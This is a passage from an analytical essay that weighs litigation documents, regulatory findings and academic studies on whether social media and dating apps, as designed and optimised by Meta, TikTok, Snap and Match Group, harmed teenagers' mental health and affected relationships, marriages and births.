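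A small average shift can also push many people past a threshold. Suppose 10 per cent of a population score badly enough to count as depressed. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone's worsens by 0.09 standard deviations, the share rises to about 11.7 per cent. Hardly anyone would notice the change in themselves, but there would be a sixth more cases. To find out whether this has happened among teenagers, researchers would need to remove the platforms from whole schools at once, so that pupils did not stop using them while their friends carried on.

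## What the companies knew and intended

Several lawsuits have made public internal documents from Meta, TikTok and Snap, including Meta's unpublished deactivation study, which came out in November 2025. These documents help to show whether the companies foresaw the harms people blame on their products and carried on anyway.

The documents released so far are a biased sample. Chapman and Steinberg (2026) note in *What US Lawsuits Reveal About Platform Design That DSA Reports Don’t* that these documents largely support the plaintiffs' arguments, and that the companies say they have not had a full opportunity to present other evidence. A quoted email is good evidence that an employee held a view, but much weaker evidence that the company did. In some cases only the plaintiffs' description of a document is public, and that description is itself an allegation.

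### Project Mercury

In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen and asked selected users to deactivate Facebook for a week. According to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), those who stopped felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less.

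School districts suing Meta allege that it then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. Their filing quotes an unnamed researcher at Meta who wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes, according to The Jakarta Post's *meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of facebook instagram* (2025). The districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. (This accusation is stronger if teenage girls took part in the study than if only adults did.)

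Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a reply quoted by Fast Company, he wrote that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, and that this showed nothing about the actual effect of using it.

Stone's objection is reasonable, but it applies to every deactivation experiment, including the published ones. It is also a reason to run a better study, in which Meta could have asked people beforehand whether they thought Facebook was bad for them, then checked whether only those who said yes felt better. Such a study would still leave some doubt, because people who think Facebook is bad for them may be right.

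The result was probably not a fluke, since academics' much larger six-week experiment in the same year also found a small improvement. A benefit after only one week is a little surprising, because Haidt and Rausch would expect people to be suffering from withdrawal at that point.

It is unclear why Meta stopped the research. The method may have been flawed and the result also unwelcome, and managers tend to look harder for flaws in results they dislike. But if the quotations are accurate, at least one researcher at Meta believed in 2020 that the company had causal evidence of harm, so from then on Meta could not call the harm unforeseen, though it could still reasonably dispute it.

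The lawsuits may also make such evidence rarer by giving companies a reason not to study harm, since their findings could later be used against them in court.

### The audit that Facebook did not carry out

Some employees had raised concerns before Project Mercury. Duffy's *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show* describes a proposal that Facebook researchers wrote in autumn 2018. They wanted to work with outside experts on a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use, such as video autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications about likes. They hypothesised that such features could produce frequent, automatic behaviour that users did not want, and that this might be related to lower well-being.

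The researchers noted that Facebook addiction had no medical definition. They therefore proposed to look for patterns of use that people found hard to control despite harm to their lives, and to correct whatever Facebook was contributing to them. A separate document covering public relations described pre-empting regulation and improving users' well-being as possible benefits of an audit, but teams were told to consider the possible loss of engagement.

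Facebook never carried out the audit. Meta's spokeswoman, Liza Crenshaw, says the company did other research on the subject, which led to parental controls and safer default settings for teenagers. In May 2019 the company published a survey of 20,000 users, which found that about 3 per cent of American users had "problematic use", meaning that they felt they lacked control over their use of Facebook and had trouble with sleep, work or relationships because of it. The rate was highest among teenagers and young adults. Among 200 million American users, 3 per cent would be 6 million people.

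The 2018 proposal shows that staff suspected particular features of causing harm and that some of them wanted to fix the problem, but it doesn't establish that those features caused harm. The 2019 survey is firmer evidence of how many people reported trouble, though it relied on users to judge the cause. Meta published the survey, so it is hard to accuse the company of hiding that finding.

In an internal chat that has attracted more attention than the 2018 proposal, a Meta researcher called Instagram a drug, and a colleague replied that they were basically pushers. According to Briefly's *Meta allegedly buried internal research on social media harms*, Politico reported that the researcher later testified that she had been sarcastic. Even if she was serious, her remark is much weaker evidence of what Meta expected than the proposal, which named features and suggested a way to test them.

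### How much a safety tool could reduce use

According to the TikTok documents that Chapman and Steinberg describe, the company's leaders would approve tools for managing screen time only if they reduced time spent on the app by no more than 5 per cent. TikTok's teams then tracked this limit as a guardrail metric. Companies usually use guardrails to protect users from changes that raise engagement, but TikTok used this one to limit how much engagement it lost when it introduced tools meant to help users.

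For a teenager who uses TikTok for six hours a day, a cut of 5 per cent is 18 minutes. If the limit applied to the average, though, a tool could do more for heavy users and still pass. For example, if the heaviest tenth of users accounted for 30 per cent of all viewing, a tool that cut their viewing by a sixth and left everyone else's unchanged would reduce the total by 5 per cent. The rule therefore left room for effective help, but it meant that TikTok would reject a tool that reduced use by more than the limit.

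TikTok appears to have known a good deal about heavy and late-night use, according to internal figures cited in the litigation. Its studies found that 19 per cent of users aged 13 to 15, and 25 per cent of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m. The company also reportedly found that 10 million minors used the app for more than six hours a day, which it called "objectively harmful usage". That number is hard to believe, because Chapman and Steinberg also describe these users as the top 1 per cent of TikTok's minor users, which would give it a billion users under 18. At least one of the figures must be wrong or use a different definition.

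TikTok has published less about whether its safety tools work. Most American users kept the default daily screen-time reminder, but only 1.5 per cent turned on screen-time breaks. When TikTok showed people a "take a break" video, more than 90 per cent skipped it within five seconds.

The case against Snap includes similar evidence. Jacobs reports in *Meta shut down an internal study* that Snap employees acknowledged in internal emails that Snapstreaks, which reward friends for messaging each other every day, encouraged compulsive behaviour among teenagers.

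The school districts make the same general accusation against Google, which owns YouTube. Duffy writes that documents from the other companies suggest they knew their apps could harm teenagers, but this is too vague to show what anyone at YouTube expected. Google replied, as quoted by LegalReader, that YouTube is a streaming service watched mainly on televisions, not a social network, and that it has built tools for young people with advice from child-safety experts.

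### When a control group becomes an ethical problem

*TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report about a 14-page TikTok document from March 2023, which a court has sealed. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop flooding users with harmful content. It reportedly kept about 10 per cent of American users, or 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year to find out whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", a measure of engagement.

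According to the document, the control group included a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's reviewers looked at the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. They found that 73 per cent had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles without breaking TikTok's rules, and almost 10 per cent broke them. These findings describe what the old version recommended to him, but can't establish that he would have lived if he had been given the new one. TikTok responded that it is committed to users' safety.

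Companies routinely withhold a change from some users to serve as a control group. Without control groups, a company would often not know whether its safety features worked. If TikTok had given everyone the safer feed in June and teenagers had watched less distressing material in July, the reason might have been the end of the school term. Safety features can also backfire, as the sleep reminder on the Chinese video platform did.

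Doctors face the same problem and handle it with a principle called equipoise. They may randomly assign patients to two treatments while experts are genuinely uncertain which is better for the patient. Once the evidence clearly favours one, they have to offer it to everybody. If TikTok did not know whether the new feed protected people, it had a good reason to test that. But on Bloomberg's account, TikTok was testing whether the safer feed reduced engagement, and uncertainty about that does not justify withholding a protection from people who may need it.

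The test also seems to have been much larger than necessary. With the viewing figures in the earlier sample-size table, comparing 15 million people with the other 135 million would detect a change in watch time of about 0.1 per cent. To detect a change of 1 per cent, TikTok could have held back about 142,000 people, roughly a hundredth as many. A long test can be justified, since some effects take a year to appear, but it needn't include millions of people. Medical trials of serious treatments often have an independent committee that can stop them early if one group is doing much worse.

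The second accusation is that TikTok gave people fake safety controls. New York State alleges in a lawsuit that TikTok ran "ghost" and "placebo" experiments on thousands of children and teenagers. The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments* (2026) reports that one of these involved Algo Refresh, a tool for resetting recommendations. Some young users allegedly received a version that did nothing, while TikTok tracked their use of the app and its advertising revenue. The complaint also cites employees who warned that withholding real controls conflicted with being open with users. In other tests, it alleges, TikTok switched off safety filters for randomly chosen people without telling them.

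TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. It says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new products and features to see how they work in the real world.

A placebo reset button could show how much of a real button's effect comes from pressing it, since people who press one may feel more in control and watch differently even if their feed stays the same. But patients in a placebo trial know that they may get the placebo, and have agreed to that. If the allegation is true, teenagers asked TikTok to stop showing them certain things, and TikTok led some of them to believe that it had. This would be worse than Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, in which the company failed to ask for consent but did not pretend to grant anyone's request.

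### What the American courts have decided

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who says she became addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too. Meta argues that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app.

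Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The verdict is therefore about design, which makes it more relevant here than a verdict about content would be. But the jury applied the civil standard of more likely than not, and it decided only one person's case. A platform could badly harm one woman while barely affecting the average user.

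A company can be negligent without intending harm if it fails to take reasonable care. To award punitive damages, a California jury must find malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety. The jurors therefore seem to have concluded that the companies were worse than careless, though an appeal court may disagree.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. By October, a court there had ordered the company to pay $942 million and make its platforms safer. New Mexico also won a $25 billion penalty that month, but that case does not show that Meta's products are addictive, because it was about misleading statements on privacy, misinformation and hate speech (Los Angeles Times, *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading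 Facebook users about data privacy*, 2026).

The largest trial on addictive design began in August 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California, after 29 states sued Meta in 2023. It ended within about a week, without a verdict. On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). It also agreed to put a hard cap on children's daily use, stop sending them push notifications during weekday school hours and limit features such as like counts. A separate agreement with Texas brought the possible total to about $18 billion (AEI, 2026, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*). Of this, $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube.

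Because the parties settled, the court never decided whether the states' allegations were true. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or to avoid a larger penalty, bad publicity or its chief executive's testimony. Florida and New Mexico did not sign the settlement, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. If Meta leaves its products unchanged in those two states, researchers could study the effects of the settlement's changes by comparing teenagers there with teenagers elsewhere, before and after the changes.

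Other cases have also ended without a verdict. TikTok settled with Alabama in September for at least $100 million. A second Los Angeles trial, in a case brought by two teenagers, ended when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on 2 November, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. Thousands of lawsuits remain, and more are being filed. Wisconsin sued TikTok on 18 November. According to The National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #518*, Rhode Island followed on 23 November, alleging that TikTok designed its app to drive compulsive use by children.

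### The European Commission's preliminary findings

The European Commission has been investigating the same features under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. On 6 February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Commission objected to features such as endless scrolling because constantly rewarding people with new videos could push them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings categorically false and entirely meritless. In July the Commission also told Meta to change the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram.

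On 6 November the Commission issued another preliminary finding, about the recommender behind TikTok's main feed. According to AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), the Commission objected that the more people interact with a type of video, the more of it they see, even if it concerns sadness or body image. It suggested that TikTok could stop using viewing time to choose recommendations and rely more on what users say they want. This suggestion directly concerns the choice of proxy objective, and a senior official accepted that the EU was targeting TikTok's engagement-based business model.

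The Commission's findings against TikTok are preliminary and closer to a formal accusation than a ruling, though people sometimes report them as final. TikTok can inspect the evidence, defend itself or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision and can impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum would be about $11 billion if ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had the $186 billion turnover it reportedly hoped to reach in 2025. By early November the EU had not fined TikTok at all, according to an Armenian-language report, mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). An earlier investigation, into advertising transparency, had already ended when TikTok agreed to changes.

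The same report quotes an official who said that only 0.2 per cent of TikTok's users choose the non-personalised feed that EU law requires it to offer. That might mean that people like the personalised feed, or that few of them know about the alternative or bother to change the default.

### Which effects the companies wanted

The companies clearly intended people to use their products more. TikTok's reported 5 per cent limit and its interest in stickiness make little sense otherwise. Mark Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles that Meta aimed to maximise value to users, but Meta could still have wanted more use as a sign of that value or a way to provide it.

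Intent is harder to establish for compulsive use. Meta foresaw it, since its staff considered it a serious possibility by 2018 and the company published an estimate of problematic use in 2019. Whether anyone intended it depends on how they expected a feature to work. If a team at Snap wanted streaks as a fun way to keep in touch, and later noticed that some teenagers felt unable to stop, the compulsion was a side effect. It was intended if the team expected the fear of losing a streak to bring people back each day, because it was then a means to more use. The emails, as Jacobs describes them, show awareness of the effect but not which of these the team had in mind.

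Meta and TikTok also foresaw at least the risk that users would lose sleep. TikTok counted teenagers who were active after midnight, and Meta built a setting that pauses notifications overnight. There is no sign that either company wanted people to sleep less, but TikTok's reported limit on screen-time tools suggests it would accept some lost sleep to protect engagement.

Meta's 2019 survey is the only document described above that mentions relationships. Its definition of problematic use combines them with sleep and work, so the 3 per cent figure does not measure how many people had trouble with a partner, friend or relative. None of the documents, as the press describes them, mentions births. This is weak evidence that the companies never thought about births, because most of the lawsuits concern harm to children and the lawyers had little reason to look for memos about couples or fertility.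 Dating companies had more reason to think about relationships, because many of their customers pay to find one.

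## Dating apps: what they optimise and what happened to relationships

People join a dating app hoping to leave it soon, but most apps earn money only from people who are still looking. A gap between the company's objective and its users' interests could therefore matter more here than in most businesses, especially because so many couples now meet online. *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults* (Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, 2026) puts the share of heterosexual American couples who met online at over 40 per cent by 2021, about four times the share in the early 2000s.

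That figure comes from a survey of how people met their partners, so it doesn't measure how many couples there are. In a town where 90 couples a year meet offline and 10 meet online, the online share would rise to 40 per cent if 30 of the offline couples met online instead, and the total would stay at 100. The share would also reach 40 per cent if online couples rose to 30 and offline couples fell to 45, but then a quarter fewer couples would form each year.

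### How a swiping app chooses profiles

A swiping app first filters out people who don't fit the user's chosen age range, sex or distance. It then ranks the rest and shows them one at a time. The user swipes right to like a profile or left to reject it. If two people like each other, the app notifies them of the match and lets them exchange messages.

How a dating app ranks profiles depends on what the company wants to maximise. Suppose Anna has a 60 per cent chance of liking Ben, who has a 5 per cent chance of liking her, while she and Carl each have a 30 per cent chance of liking the other. An app designed to maximise Anna's likes will show her Ben first. An app designed to maximise matches will show her Carl first, because the chance of a match is 9 per cent with him and only 3 per cent with Ben. According to *Cupid's Code* (Gilbert, 2022), Tinder used to rate each user's desirability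 by how many people swiped right on them, but has phased that system out.

The company can record every swipe, match, message and payment, but it usually can't observe what happens to a pair after they swap phone numbers. If both people delete the app a month later, they may have fallen in love, given up on dating or moved to a rival app. The dating app Hinge estimates that only about one in 500 swipes on its app leads to an exchange of phone numbers. In 2018 it began asking users whether they had met a match in person and wanted to see them again. The answers are closer to measuring what users want, but they don't show whether a lasting relationship followed.

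Lasting relationships are also hard to measure in A/B tests because they are rare. Suppose 30 per cent of users get a match during a test and 1 per cent start a lasting relationship. The sample-size formula for A/B tests gives about 15,000 users per group to detect a 5 per cent relative rise in the share who get a match, and about 630,000 per group to detect the same relative rise in the share who start a relationship. A company might therefore end up measuring matches even if it cared only about relationships.

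### Does a good match cost the company two customers?

Critics of dating apps often point out that when two users become a couple, the company loses both as customers. Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018) analyse this conflict of interest in *Matchmaker Competition and Technology Provision*. In their model, a dating service with better technology can charge more, but its customers find partners sooner and stop paying. The service may therefore have a reason to provide worse technology than it could.

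An example with invented numbers shows how better matching could reduce a dating app's revenue per subscriber. Suppose subscribers pay £20 a month. Each month, 5 per cent leave because they have found a partner and 15 per cent leave for other reasons, so the average subscriber stays for five months and pays £100. If a better algorithm doubles the share who leave because they have found a partner to 10 per cent, the average subscriber stays for four months and pays £80.

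Dating companies reply that they depend on their reputation, and that happy couples recommend the app to their single friends. If each person who leaves with a partner brings in *k* new subscribers, who go on to behave in the same way, the total revenue that follows from one subscriber is:

revenue = monthly fee ÷ (share leaving for other reasons + share finding a partner × (1 − *k*))

| New subscribers per person who finds a partner (*k*) | Revenue with the old algorithm | Revenue with the better algorithm |
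| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | £100 | £80 |
| 0.5 | £114 | £100 |
| 1 | £133 | £133 |
| 1.5 | £160 | £200 |

On these assumptions, better matching pays only if each person who finds a partner brings in more than one new subscriber. That is a demanding condition, but the company could also gain by charging more for a better service. Better matching might also give users who haven't yet found a partner enough hope to stay. If the share leaving for other reasons fell from 15 to 10 per cent, the company would break even without any referrals.

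Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted". In 2024, Match Group, which owns Hinge and Tinder, rejected a lawsuit's claim that it designed addictive apps. It said its business model was not based on advertising or engagement metrics, and that it tries to get people on dates and off its apps. To judge whether these statements are true, outsiders would need to know how the company decides which changes to launch.

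The conflict could affect an app even if nobody at the company wanted to keep users single. If staff kept the changes that left the most people subscribed after three months, a change that helped people pair off quickly would look like a failure, because couples would count as lost customers.

### Two experiments on real apps

Two experiments on working dating apps had opposite effects on the number of matches. In the first, Ignacio Rios, Daniela Saban and Fanyin Zheng redesigned how a large American app chose which profiles to show users. Most users saw only three profiles a day, and some paying users saw up to nine.

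Their algorithm made more use of each person's tastes and showed inactive users less often. It also took account of each user's recent matches. The researchers had found that each additional match made a person 8 to 15 per cent less likely to like another profile, so the algorithm could save an appealing profile until the user was getting fewer matches. Gilbert reports that it produced at least 27 per cent more matches than the app's own method.

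This is good evidence that the app had been producing fewer matches than it could have, but not that it had done so deliberately. The researchers used an idea that Saban called perhaps the least intuitive part of the design, and the company's engineers may not have thought of it. The company also agreed to the trial and kept working with the researchers to apply the algorithm in other markets, which would be surprising if it were determined to keep its users single.

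The timing rule also shows that an app can raise the total number of matches by holding back the person a user would like most. Most users might accept this if they knew about it, since they would get more matches overall, but someone who was about to meet an ideal partner might not.

The second experiment tested anonymous browsing, which lets people look at profiles without the owners finding out. Bapna, Ramaprasad and colleagues (*One-Way Mirrors in Online Dating*, 2016) gave the feature free to a random half of 100,000 new users of a large North American dating site. Those users looked at more profiles but got fewer matches, and those matches were no better.

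The researchers concluded that a visible visit works as a weak signal of interest. If a man can see that a woman looked at his profile, he may write to her. If she browses anonymously, he never finds out. The loss was greatest for women, who were less likely to write first. A site that judged anonymous browsing by the number of profiles viewed would have counted it as a success and might have charged for it.

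Matches are a better measure than profile views because they require interest from both people, but they leave out most of what users want. Two people can match and never write to each other, or write for weeks without meeting. Extra matches may be worth less than the ones a user would have had anyway. If matches rose by 27 per cent but each extra match had half the usual chance of leading to a date, dates would rise by only 13.5 per cent. The effect on lasting couples could be smaller, or negative if people with more matches gave each one less attention.

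### How cheaper search can delay couples

A dating app could also delay relationships by making it easier to look for a partner, which is what users ask of it. Economists study this with search models. In a simple one, each person meets potential partners one at a time. Each partner's value to them is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to how much that partner values them. Every meeting has a drawback of size *c*, such as effort or embarrassment. Each person sets a standard, *r*, and accepts anyone above it, and a couple forms when both accept.

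The best standard is the one at which another meeting is just worth its cost. The other person will accept with probability 1 − *r*, and the average gain from holding out for somebody better than *r* is (1 − *r*)²/2 per willing partner. So:

*c* = (1 − *r*)³/2

The chance that a meeting produces a couple is (1 − *r*)², since both people have to accept. Here is what happens as the cost of a meeting falls:

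| Cost of a meeting | Standard | Chance that a meeting makes a couple | Meetings needed on average | Value of partner minus search costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.032 | 0.6 | 16% | 6 | 0.6 |
| 0.004 | 0.8 | 4% | 25 | 0.8 |
| 0.0005 | 0.9 | 1% | 100 | 0.9 |

When meeting people takes less effort, everyone can be choosier, and the people they meet are choosier too. Each time the effort per meeting falls to an eighth, people need four times as many meetings to find a partner. If they meet one new person a week, two such falls lengthen the average search from about six weeks to nearly two years. If the app also lets them meet new people four times as fast after each fall, the search takes as long as before and they end up with better partners.

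In this model everyone benefits from easier search, even if they stay single much longer. The benefit is less certain if people misjudge their chances. Someone who keeps setting a standard of 0.9 because the app shows them attractive strangers who will never accept them may search for years without finding a better partner. Someone who wants children also has less time to wait than the model allows.

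*What Happens When Dating Goes Online?* (Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, 2026) adds two more features to a model of this kind, the number of people in the market and how informative their profiles are. A few more potential partners make an app more useful, but a very large number can bring too much choice and too many rivals, and the chance that any particular pair will match keeps falling as the market grows. When profiles reveal little, people take more chances on strangers who might turn out to be wonderful, so matches rise but more of them are mistakes.

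The model compares dating websites with the apps that followed. Older websites such as eHarmony, with its 258-question questionnaire, gave people a larger pool of potential partners and a lot of information about them. Apps made searching even easier but relied on photographs and short profiles. The model doesn't predict whether marriages will rise or fall overall, because some of these changes would increase them and others would reduce them.

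Small design choices can also change how choosy people are. Gilbert describes a model by Saban and Yash Kanoria in which, when men outnumber women, men do better if only women can make the first move, because men then face less rejection. Users in the model also do better if the app hides ratings of how desirable people are, because people who can see the ratings hold out for the most popular users and may leave when nobody replies.

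### What happened when Tinder reached American colleges

Tinder's founders promoted it through fraternities and sororities, which are social clubs at American colleges. In 2013, a Tinder representative at Tufts University estimated that 80 per cent of fraternity and sorority members there used the app and that 40 per cent of all undergraduates had downloaded it. Tinder introduced swiping in May 2013 and released an Android version in July, so it became widely available just before the autumn term.

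Büyükeren and colleagues used this to study the app's effects. They analysed about 1.1 million responses to a health survey of full-time undergraduates at some 500 colleges between 2008 and 2019. Using a difference-in-differences design, they compared the change among fraternity and sorority members after Tinder's launch with the change among other students at the same college. The two groups' sexual activity had followed parallel trends before the launch, which makes the comparison more believable.

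| Outcome | Average among all students | Change among Greek students relative to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual partners in the past year | 1.49 | +0.22 |
| Had sex in the past year | 67.4% | +3.1 points |
| In a relationship | 47.3% | No significant change |
| Living with a partner | 11.4% | No significant change |
| Sexually assaulted in the past year | 8.7% | +1.9 points |
| Had chlamydia in the past year | 1.3% | +0.6 points |

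The increase in partners was uneven. The share of students with at least one partner rose by about 5 per cent of its average, but the share with more than eight rose by about 35 per cent. The increases tended to be larger among men. Students were no more or less likely to report abusive or difficult relationships.

The rise in reported sexual assault is the most serious finding. Some of it may reflect greater willingness to report, since campaigns against campus assault in those years focused particularly on fraternities. But that would not explain the rise in chlamydia. Fraternity and sorority members also became more likely to have taken an HIV test, so extra testing may account for part of that rise.

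An index of mental health problems such as loneliness, anxiety and severe depression improved by 0.033 standard deviations among students in fraternities and sororities, with a clearer improvement among women. The researchers suggest that attention on the app may have raised students' self-esteem. Makarin also worked on the study that found Facebook's arrival harmed students' mental health, so his choice of methods is unlikely to explain the contrast. The average could still hide harm to some students, and the improvement was larger when the researchers left out victims of assault.

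The finding that lasting relationships changed little is weaker than it looks, because the survey did not ask about commitment and the researchers used living with a partner as a proxy. The average student was 21, and many fraternity and sorority members live in chapter houses, where a partner may not be able to move in. Someone who met a future spouse on Tinder at 20 and married at 28 would not be counted as having found a lasting relationship.

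The comparison within colleges also can't detect an effect that both groups shared. The researchers therefore compared colleges with many Greek students to colleges with few, where Tinder was less popular. At colleges with many Greek students, other students became more likely to live with a partner after the launch. At a college with the average share of Greek students, about 10 per cent, the estimate for all students implies a rise of about 0.5 percentage points in the share living with a partner.

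Tinder may therefore have helped some people form serious relationships, particularly those who went to few parties and club events. This evidence is weaker than the comparison within colleges, because colleges with many fraternities may have been changing in other ways. The researchers estimate that raising a college's Tinder use from the 25th percentile to the median would increase the share of students living with a partner by 2.1 percentage points, but they warn that this is a large extrapolation. To produce that much extra use, a college with no fraternity or sorority members would need 47 per cent of its students to join, and almost no college has a share that high.

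Across whole colleges, the researchers found no significant rise in sexual assault, which is consistent with the finding for Greek students. If Tinder raised assaults by 1.9 points among Greek students and not at all among others, the average at a typical college would rise by only 0.2 points, which the comparison between colleges is too imprecise to detect.

For American students in the years it covers, this study is fairly strong evidence against the claim that dating apps caused the decline in sex among young adults, because the app's arrival raised sexual activity among those most exposed to it. It provides little evidence about people in their thirties, or about the effects of dating apps since 2019.

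### Marriages and divorces by county

Ershov and colleagues studied people of all ages. They compared how often people in each American county used dating sites or apps with how many marriages and divorces the county registered the following year. For websites, they used records of computer use from 2002 to 2013. For apps, they combined two panels of phone users covering 2017 to 2023, leaving out 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic.

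| Effect of a 1% rise in use | Marriages | Divorces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dating websites, 2002–2013 | No significant change | +0.50% |
| Dating apps, 2017–2023 | −0.40% | −0.33% |

The paper explains the results with a search model. Websites may have made divorce more attractive by showing married people that they could find somebody else. The rise in divorces came mainly from use by people over 35, who were more likely to be married, while use by younger people increased marriages. Apps may have made searching so easy, and profiles so uninformative, that fewer meetings led to marriage.

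The explanation for the fall in divorces in the app era is less convincing. The researchers point out that fewer marriages should mean fewer divorces, but they measured both in the year after the app use, and few couples divorce within a year of marrying. They also suggest that couples who pair off despite having so many alternatives are better matched, but this too would take years to show up in divorces. Something else that lowers both marriages and divorces, such as a shortage of money for weddings and lawyers, would fit the timing better.

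The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with national trends. If a 1 per cent rise in use always lowered marriages by 0.40 per cent, a doubling of use would lower them by 24 per cent. Büyükeren and colleagues cite surveys showing that the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 who had used online dating rose from 10 per cent in 2013 to 27 per cent in 2015. Yet the national marriage rate stayed at around 7 per 1,000 people from 2013 to 2016, according to the National Center for Health Statistics. People that young rarely marry, and a recovering economy may have hidden some of the effect, but the estimate is still unlikely to hold for large changes in use.

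### Can neighbouring counties show what caused the fall?

A county with many single people will have more dating-app users and may also have fewer weddings, even if the apps have no effect. To isolate the apps' effect, Ershov and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts local app use but is assumed to affect the outcome in no other way. Their main instrument was dating-app use in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away. Apps show people profiles from nearby areas, so when more people join in one county, the app becomes more useful in nearby counties.

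Suppose that when dating-app use in neighbouring counties rises by 10 per cent, a county's own use rises by 1 per cent and its marriages fall by 0.4 per cent. If app use in neighbouring counties affects the county's marriages only through its own app use, the 1 per cent rise in its own use must have lowered marriages by 0.4 per cent.

Now suppose that a large factory closes and couples across the region put off their weddings. People with less work spend more time on dating apps, so use rises in every county. If this accounts for 0.3 of the 0.4 per cent fall in marriages, the true effect of the app is only 0.1 per cent. In general:

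estimate = true effect + (effect of neighbours through other routes ÷ effect of neighbours on the county's own use)

If neighbours' use is only weakly linked to the county's own use, the denominator is small, and even a slight effect through some other route can seriously distort the estimate. A common rule of thumb is that a statistic measuring the strength of this link should be above 10. In the app era, one standard version of the statistic is 2.6 for marriages and 2.2 for divorces. The researchers report a different version that is above 100, but they acknowledge the low figures and advise caution.

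Neighbouring counties could plausibly affect local marriages in several other ways. Counties 30 kilometres apart share employers, housing markets and churches. People can also live in one county and marry in the next, where the wedding may be registered. The researchers also used neighbouring counties' income, population and social media use as instruments, which assumes that none of these affects local marriages directly. For income, that is hard to believe in a region where many people commute.

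As one check, they replaced the neighbouring counties with randomly chosen ones and found no effect. This shows that the method doesn't produce an effect from just any set of counties, but it can't rule out regional trends, because a random county in another part of the country shares neither the factory closure nor the dating market. They also tried counties up to 200 kilometres away and got results in the same direction, which makes very local causes less likely but doesn't rule out wider regional ones.

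In the simpler comparison, which does not use neighbours, app use had no significant link with marriages. The coefficient was −0.014, compared with −0.636 with the instrument. Measurement error may explain part of the gap, since some counties had only a few people in the panels and random errors push a simple estimate towards zero. But it could explain the whole gap only if about 98 per cent of the variation in measured use were noise.

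The results for sexually transmitted infections raise further doubts. The same method implies that a 1 per cent rise in app use lowers gonorrhoea by 0.84 per cent, so doubling use would nearly halve it, which seems implausible. The study does agree with the Tinder study on one point, finding that app use by people under 35 raised chlamydia.

The county study gives some reason to suspect that dating apps reduced marriages, but it is much weaker evidence than the study of Tinder at colleges. The estimate of 0.40 per cent should not be used to calculate how many marriages apps have prevented.

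### Optimisation or the mere existence of the apps

None of these studies isolates the effect of optimisation on relationships. The Tinder study measures what happened when the app became available and its founders promoted it to particular students. A version of Tinder with randomly ordered profiles and no A/B testing might have had much the same effect, since students would still have learned who nearby was interested in them. The county study measures how much people used dating services, regardless of what the companies were trying to maximise.

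The county study gives slightly better evidence on whether apps' objectives matter, because it separates apps aimed at people who want serious relationships from more casual ones. A 1 per cent rise in use lowered marriages by 0.18 per cent for the serious apps and 0.16 per cent for the casual ones. If casual apps' objectives were the main problem, one would expect a larger difference. But the researchers sorted the apps by intended users, mostly with ChatGPT's help, and an app aimed at people who want serious relationships may still optimise for subscriptions.

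The two experiments on real apps isolate changes in design, and the one that redesigned the algorithm also isolates a change in how an app pursues an objective, but neither followed users beyond matches. To test how an app's objective affects relationships, a company could use an algorithm tuned to raise subscriptions in some cities and one tuned to raise second dates in others, so that the two groups would not compete for the same partners. A year later it could ask everyone who had joined, including those who had since left, whether they were living with a partner. If about 10 per cent were, detecting a difference of one percentage point would take about 14,400 answers per group, or several times that to allow for differences between cities.

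## Whether smartphones lowered birth rates

Studies of dating apps have measured matches, partners and marriages, but not births. In 2026 two pairs of economists used official birth statistics to argue that smartphones had substantially lowered birth rates. Their evidence concerns phones and mobile networks, so it can't show whether companies' optimisation of apps contributed.

### What has to be explained

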